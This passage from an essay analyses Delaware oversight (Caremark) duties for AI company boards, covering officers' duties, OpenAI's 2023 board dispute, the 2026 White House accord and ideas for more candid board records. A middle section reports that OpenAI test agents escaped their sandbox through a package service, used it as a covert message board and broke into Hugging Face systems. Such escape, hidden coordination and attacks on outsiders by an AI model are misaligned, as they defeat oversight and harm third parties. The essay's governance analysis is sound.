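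The Stanford post makes a more detailed argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the process that improves it, so that each version becomes better at making the next. It focuses on systems whose changes last and compound with limited human checking. If such a system changes its own code without keeping reliable logs, managers may be unable to reconstruct why it behaves as it does, which would leave them with nothing to report to the board.

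The post argues that companies choose this outcome. Logs, human approval and skilled reviewers cost money, so a company that leaves them out has made a rational decision to save that money. According to the post, this makes the failure deliberate and the question of bad faith easier to approach.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a deliberate decision to bad faith. Directors often deliberately decide to save money, and even a foolish saving is not bad faith unless they knew they were failing in their duty. The post accepts that a governance failure alone does not prove they knew. Its strongest case is one in which the company's lawyers warned directors that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead without adequate controls.

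Such a warning would be powerful evidence, but a stockholder might never see it because the company could withhold it as legal advice, as Boeing presumably did with its December 2018 memo. The post also suggests that directors would have a bad-faith problem if they ignored a lawyer's briefing on SB 53, but not if they never received one. If courts accepted that distinction without qualification, a board would be safer if its lawyers said nothing. Prong one is supposed to remove that advantage, because directors can be liable for knowingly leaving themselves without information.

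This debate may soon matter to a listed company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the filing would help a stockholder argue that control over self-improving systems is mission critical, but it would also help the directors argue that the pace of this work is a business decision.

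Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, takes a more cautious view in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that AI changes what counts as proof of good faith but not the legal standard. He focuses mostly on companies that use AI to detect fraud or filter employees' complaints. If the software misses a problem, the directors have not ignored a warning, because none reached them. But if they learn that the software is failing and do nothing, a judge might infer that they consciously disregarded the failure.

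This point applies to developers that use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A fall in alerts would be as ambiguous as the fall in employees' reports at Boeing, because the models might be behaving better or the monitor might have stopped detecting misbehavior. Under Matera's approach, directors don't need to understand how the monitor works, but they should ask whether anyone has tested it.

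Meson, a corporate lawyer, accepts Matera's account and also thinks the decision to build or deploy AI can expose directors to liability before anyone turns the system on. He expects courts to judge companies by the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But an unused system has usually caused the company little loss, so there may be nothing to recover. And like the stock exchange guide in *SolarWinds*, the framework can help a judge see what a reasonable reporting system looks like, but a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

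Matera's narrower position fits the existing cases best. Laws passed since *SolarWinds* have given stockholders more violations to plead but have not lowered the standard for bad faith.

### Officers who know more than the board

In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. The case involved the company's head of human resources and allegations of sexual misconduct. As Meson and the Stanford post describe the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems within their areas of responsibility and must report red flags to the board.

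Officer liability addresses part of the problem at Boeing, where managers allegedly kept the MAX's defects from the directors. At an AI company, the officer in charge of research or security is likely to learn of a dangerous result long before the board does. An officer who knows that a model has evaded its controls and that the directors should hear about it, but doesn't tell them, could be liable for bad faith. An officer sued in this way also lacks the directors' protection against damages for carelessness.

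But to sue officers on the company's behalf without the board's consent, a stockholder must show that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue. Boeing's stockholders failed to show this in their claims against its officers. If an AI company's officers hid a danger from honest directors, those directors would be well placed to decide whether to sue, and the stockholder would probably have to leave the decision to them. The duty in *McDonald's* is therefore most useful to a board that is willing to enforce it against the company's officers.

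Officers may also respond to the duty by sending the board too much information. An officer who forwards every test result can claim to have reported the danger, while the directors may miss the important one among hundreds. Bad faith would then be harder to prove against either the officer or the directors.

### When harm to outsiders becomes the company's loss

A Caremark claim is derivative, so it recovers the company's losses. If an AI system injures people who own no stock in the company, their injuries count only as far as they cost the company money through damages, fines, lost customers or emergency repairs. The victims may have their own claims against the company, but they cannot use Caremark to sue its directors.

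For Boeing, the two kinds of harm were closely connected, because the crashes were also very expensive for the company. The connection could be much weaker for AI. Criminals might use a model to defraud thousands of people, and nobody might be able to prove which company's model they used. Or a model might contribute to a disaster that costs far more than its developer could pay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn a company $3 billion and carry a 1% chance of an accident costing outsiders $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the company could pay only $200 billion before running out of money, its expected loss would be $2 billion. Stockholders would gain on average, even though the expected harm to outsiders far exceeds what the company earns from the release. If the release were lawful and the directors considered it in good faith, a Caremark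 claim would be unlikely to succeed. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh the harm to outsiders, but the people at risk could not sue to enforce that duty.

The threat of liability is also less effective for very large disasters, because directors can lose no more than their insurance and their own wealth, whether an accident costs the company $1 billion or $100 billion. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors' representatives could pursue the claim against the directors, but they could not recover more than that.

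Small penalties create the opposite problem. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A suit to recover one such fine would cost more than it recovered. A near miss might cost the company nothing, leaving a stockholder no damages to claim even if it revealed that the board had no idea what was happening. Oversight suits are therefore least useful while a warning could still prevent a disaster.

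### The suits so far

Stockholders have begun to sue directors over AI, but the examples from 2026 concern training data rather than safety. A derivative suit filed in California on 24 April accuses Adobe's chief executive and thirteen other current and former officers and directors of breach of duty, waste of company assets and misleading statements to stockholders, among other claims (The D&O Diary, 2026). Another suit, filed in Washington state on 30 June, names fourteen of Microsoft's directors and officers (The D&O Diary, 2026). Both followed accusations that the companies had used copyrighted works to train AI without permission.

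It makes sense for copyright to come first. It is positive law, the owners of the works can sue the company directly, and their claims can cause large losses that stockholders then try to recover from directors. AI safety laws are newer, and so far there are fewer established ways for a violation to cost the company money.

A brief search in December 2026 found no derivative suit or Section 220 demand over AI safety at a frontier developer. According to the Stanford post, nobody had yet brought an oversight case over self-improving AI either. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no stockholder has tried, because a Section 220 demand is a private letter and may never become public if the company hands over the records or the stockholder gives up.

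## What the threat would do to AI boards' oversight and records

The six deficiencies Strine listed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* can serve as questions about AI boards even before anyone sues. Outsiders can partly tell from the companies' published policies whether a committee covers safety, whether managers must report to the directors, and how often. But they rarely see the records that would show whether warnings reach the directors or how the directors respond.

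### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has the clearest board-level structure. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI promised that managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models and that the committee could delay a release. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a further commitment that the committee can demand safety measures or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

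However, the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Stockholders own shares in the public benefit corporation, so a Caremark suit would target that corporation's directors. Under the 2025 terms, Kolter attends that board's meetings only as an observer. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, which would help those directors argue that the committee served both boards. But a stockholder who made a Section 220 demand on the company might not get the committee's minutes, because they are the foundation's records.

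Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version required a designated officer to update the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and complaints about that officer could go to a director. Before proceeding with a more capable model, the chief executive and the officer had to send their decision, the supporting report and any internal or outside feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is close to the mandatory reporting Strine looked for at Blue Bell. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and a company can always revise a reporting duty it has imposed on itself.

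Google and Meta put these decisions further from their directors. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework assigned the review of dangerous capabilities to councils of employees. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, assigned release decisions to a leadership team. Neither document set a schedule for reports to the board. The directors may hear about AI safety through other channels, such as their audit committees, but the frameworks themselves describe systems for managers, which Strine distinguished from a system for the board.

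California's SB 53 imposes one reporting duty that the companies cannot revise. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a board's minutes and papers showed no such report for a year, a stockholder could allege that the company broke the law and that the board lacked a reporting system. But the duty covers only what employees choose to report, so a quarter without reports may mean only that employees are afraid to make them.

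| Question | What companies have promised or must do | What outsiders can verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a board committee cover safety? | OpenAI has one at its foundation | That it exists and who sits on it |
| Must managers report to directors? | OpenAI promised briefings on major models, and Anthropic's 2024 policy required updates on breaches | Very little without inspecting records |
| Is there a schedule? | SB 53 requires quarterly sharing of certain staff reports | Not whether the directors discuss them |
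| Can staff warnings reach directors? | Anthropic's 2024 policy and SB 53 provide a route | Usually only what leaks or what the company discloses |

### What OpenAI's board heard before November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board governed a nonprofit, which had no stockholders to bring a Caremark claim. But the dispute produced unusually detailed accounts of what managers told the directors of an AI company.

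Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could hardly know how well those processes worked.

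The journalist Keach Hagey gives an example in *The Optimist* (2025). At a board meeting in the winter of 2022, Altman said that a joint safety body of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the body had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the body's approval. The independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

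Minutes of the first meeting could truthfully have recorded that management reported three safety approvals, even though two of them did not exist. A judge would probably have counted that entry as evidence of oversight, and nobody would have needed to sanitize the minutes. The error came to light only because a director asked for the documents behind the report.

OpenAI disputes Toner's interpretation. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, cited this finding in reply to Toner. He and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders can't compare its evidence with Toner's account.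 The finding is also compatible with much of what she said, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over inaccurate safety reports without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former director, testified about a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Some of his evidence was second-hand. He had sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. At a company with stockholders, a memo like this might count under SB 21 as material for a board decision, but a stockholder could inspect it only if someone had kept a copy.

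### When directors learned of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and went looking for the answers. They escaped their test environment through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

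The table follows the account that OpenAI published in August, with the last row taken from a post by OpenAI (2026) dated 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI evidently knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes through Artifactory and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
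| 5–6 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Incident leaders, though the message board's importance was not apparent to them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | Responders, then executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The Safety and Security Committee, which was receiving regular briefings |

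The committee therefore knew by about 21 July. Neither document shows when any director first heard of the attack, or whether directors had heard of the warnings in May and June. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. For a Caremark claim, a stockholder would have to show that this knowledge passed from the internal team to the board.

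At OpenAI, information seems not to have passed reliably even from responders to the leaders responsible for incidents. On 27 June responders recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but eight days later those leaders did not appreciate this. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If none of them reached the directors, the case resembles Boeing before the Lion Air crash, when managers allegedly kept employees' concerns from the board.

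That resemblance would probably not be enough. OpenAI had a safety committee and Boeing did not, and the dismissal of the SolarWinds suit suggests that having even a poorly informed committee can defeat a prong one claim. A failure to pass on a warning within the company also does not show that any director acted in bad faith.

Since 21 July, though, no OpenAI director could plausibly claim not to know that the company's agents can escape a test and attack another firm. If something similar happened again, a court would examine what the board did after that date. OpenAI has so far done more than Boeing's board, which put off an investigation after the first 737 MAX crash. OpenAI began an investigation under the committee's oversight, hired outside experts, and stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

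OpenAI also promised a new protocol for escalating signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. According to OpenAI's outline, the protocol will set severity levels, name the teams that must respond and specify who can pause a system. The outline does not identify a level at which someone must tell the committee. A rule with a deadline, such as notifying the committee's chair within 24 hours of an agent reaching the internet without permission, would answer Strine's question about mandatory reporting much better. It would also create a dated record of when the directors knew.

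The June access to an Australian Medicare portal became public only in September, but the delay doesn't show when the directors learned of it. They might have heard in June and agreed to keep the matter confidential during an investigation, in which case a stockholder would ask what they did over the summer, a prong two question. Or they might have learned of it shortly before the disclosure, and the stockholder would ask why nobody had told them earlier, a prong one question. The date the directors were first told would decide which claim to bring, and companies seldom publish it.

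### Why directors might choose real oversight

AI safety is harder for these boards to overlook than sanitation was for Blue Bell's board. Stanford Law School notes that no court has yet held the safety of self-improving AI to be mission critical, though a company's own public warnings could make it hard to deny that safety is important. A disaster could also hurt the directors and their families, and in the earlier model, a large enough personal stake made real oversight the directors' best choice regardless of what courts did.

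A director who has read about a public incident such as the Hugging Face attack in a newspaper gains little legal protection from keeping it out of the minutes, because a stockholder can prove the board's knowledge without them. It is safer to record the questions the board asked and the answers it received, though someone has to do the work needed to give the board good answers.

A standing committee, which *Marchand* rewards, can also make real oversight less burdensome. In the model, the extra burden of real oversight outweighed the 0.6 it saved directors in expected litigation losses. Much of that burden is presumably the effort of learning enough to challenge managers. A committee that meets every month, has its own technical adviser and already receives test results can ask one more hard question with little extra effort. If the extra burden fell below 0.6, the threat of a suit would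 be enough to make real oversight the best option, even for directors who cared only about their own burden and litigation losses.

That depends on who sits on the committee. If its members only meet four times a year to hear managers' presentations, they satisfy much of Strine's list but may never learn enough to ask the question.

### Why the records might become less candid

Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a written forecast is easy to quote against its author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board estimates a 1% chance of a serious accident from each of 20 releases and approves them all. If the estimates are right and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%. If an accident happens, a stockholder can quote minutes in which the directors accepted the risk, even though the estimate was correct and the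 decision may have been reasonable. The stockholder would have much less to quote if the board had recorded only that "risks remain within acceptable levels."

A careful risk estimate should help directors in the Court of Chancery, where the business judgment rule normally protects a considered decision to take a lawful risk. But injured outsiders can sue the company in other courts, before juries. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported an experiment in which mock jurors tended to punish companies more if the companies had weighed the cost of safety measures against the lives at stake. A lawyer who knows of this research has a reason to keep numerical risk estimates out of board papers.

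*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that documenting risk decisions lowers a responsible developer's liability, and cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said this about nuclear operators. That is plausible for a company whose documents show it took sensible precautions, but less so for one whose documents show that it considered a precaution and rejected it to save three weeks. Such a company also has the most to hide. The same paper describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance procedures. Directors can overlook a danger in the same way even when their committee meets on schedule.

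Legal advice may affect how managers describe a risk as well as whether they mention it. A Stanford Law School post advises general counsel to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a compliance obligation, but it also notes that the more the records treat it as an efficiency project, the harder bad faith will be to plead. A lawyer trying only to protect the directors might therefore prefer the language of efficiency. Minutes about "iteration speed" and "resource allocation" would make a later suit look like a complaint about business risk, as in *SolarWinds*. SB 53 limits this tactic because a legal duty remains a legal duty even if the board describes it as a business choice.

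Directors also depend on managers to explain what the tests mean. Few could tell from the raw results whether a model failed to attack a computer because the model was safe or because the safety test was too easy to pass. A director who doubts the explanation may hesitate to put an objection in writing, since the managers know more and the objection may prove naive.

*AI in the Boardroom*, by Bafus, Bell and Grasso, suggests that AI tools could make boards less reliant on management's account. It also recommends policies on which tools directors use and how long the tools keep information, because the stored data could come out in litigation. A director's private questions to a chatbot about a safety report might be a more honest record of her worries than the minutes. If her company deletes them after a week, it protects confidential information but also destroys that record. At an AI company,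 she might also be using the company's own model to check the company's claims about that model.

The likeliest result of these pressures is more oversight on Strine's measures, with no matching gain in candour.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that calls for some of the same structures as *Marchand*. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure managers fix the problems. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and assigns no federal agency to supervise it.

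Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report would be due in early February 2027.

On 3 December officials met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and announced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

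Such a committee would give Google and Meta the board-level structure their 2025 frameworks lack. It would also bring outside reports to directors who now hear mostly from managers. If the auditor found a serious flaw and the minutes recorded no response, a stockholder could argue that the directors had received a red flag and ignored it.

The committee may still do little, because an aim to hold one meeting is a weak commitment. A company could meet the deadline with an hour-long review of whether it has hired an auditor. The accord isn't positive law, so breaking it would not by itself supply the legal violation that SolarWinds' stockholders lacked. But keeping it would help directors defeat a prong one claim as soon as the committee starts meeting, before anyone knows whether the committee is effective.

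The auditor clause has a similar problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls it now reviews, another could limit the review to a few minor risks, and both could claim to comply with the accord. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards.

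### What could make the records more candid

Regulators or stockholders could ask that every safety committee's minutes cover a set list of topics. After the Hugging Face attack, a useful list might include serious incidents since the last meeting, when staff first noticed each one and when a director first heard of it, tests that managers skipped or shortened, and the reasons for each decision to go ahead. Kierans and colleagues similarly want a national standard to require companies to document the trade-offs they make between risks and their reasons for making them.

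If boards had a list of items for minutes to cover, a topic's absence from the minutes would be stronger evidence that directors didn't discuss it, because minutes would rarely leave out what they did discuss. The main objection is that company secretaries would fill in the list with standard phrases. Dates and names are more useful than descriptions because someone can check them against emails and system logs, and a false date is riskier to write than a vague sentence.

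Under a second change, if a director or a senior safety employee objected to a release in writing, managers would have to reply in writing before the board decided. Both documents would go into the board papers, which would then show the response as well as the warning. Having both on record helped Boeing's later board. Because the board would be deciding on the release, the exchange would also fall within SB 21's list of records that stockholders can inspect.

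That exposure is also the main difficulty. Directors might press a colleague to raise her objection privately before she puts it in writing. Managers might reply to every objection with forty pages that no director has time to read. A strict page limit on replies would deal with the second problem, but the first would remain unless written objections became routine. The board could make them routine by asking a committee member to write the case against every major release, so that a written objection would no longer signal a crisis.

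Outside auditors could do more than either rule if they saw the underlying evidence. At the 2022 meeting Hagey describes, Toner exposed the false report by asking for the approvals themselves. An auditor with access to test results, logs and staff could regularly check claims this way and report the findings to the committee without managers editing them first. Such audits would make it harder to pass off a ritual as real oversight, and that difficulty mattered most in the model.

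The auditor's value depends on who sets the scope of the work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse how its agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period included the attack, so the limit made sense for a study of the agents, but it excluded the alerts of May and June, which bear most on whether staff passed warnings upwards. OpenAI did not hide those alerts, since it described them in its own report, but the outsiders' 91-page analysis did not check that account. If the board committee chose the auditor and set the scope, managers would have less room to exclude their own decisions from review.

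The strongest objection is that auditors can protect directors who ignore a problem. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care, so a favorable report on a narrow question could become the directors' best defense. Auditors who depend on a few AI companies for income also have a reason to go easy on them. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work. These would help, as would requiring auditors to state at the start of each report what they asked to see and did not get.

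The remaining proposal is legal protection for people who give warnings in good faith. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something strange may have less protection. The law also does not address the risk to directors that a colleague's suggestion can be used as evidence against them, as Arthur Collins's email was at Boeing.

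American courts already limit the use of some evidence for a related reason. When a company repairs a staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was at fault, because allowing this could discourage repairs. A legislature could make a similar rule for directors, so that a proposal to improve oversight would not count as proof that its author knew the old system was inadequate. Under that rule, Collins would have had less to fear from writing to Calhoun.

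A broad version of this rule would hide the strongest evidence in the most serious cases. If a director wrote that the company was about to release a model its own staff considered dangerous, and the board released it anyway, stockholders would need that message to prove bad faith. A narrower rule could protect only the author and let stockholders use the warning against directors who received it and did nothing. Those other directors might then try harder to stop the author from writing it, so the narrower rule would work best alongside one that made written objections a routine part of each release.
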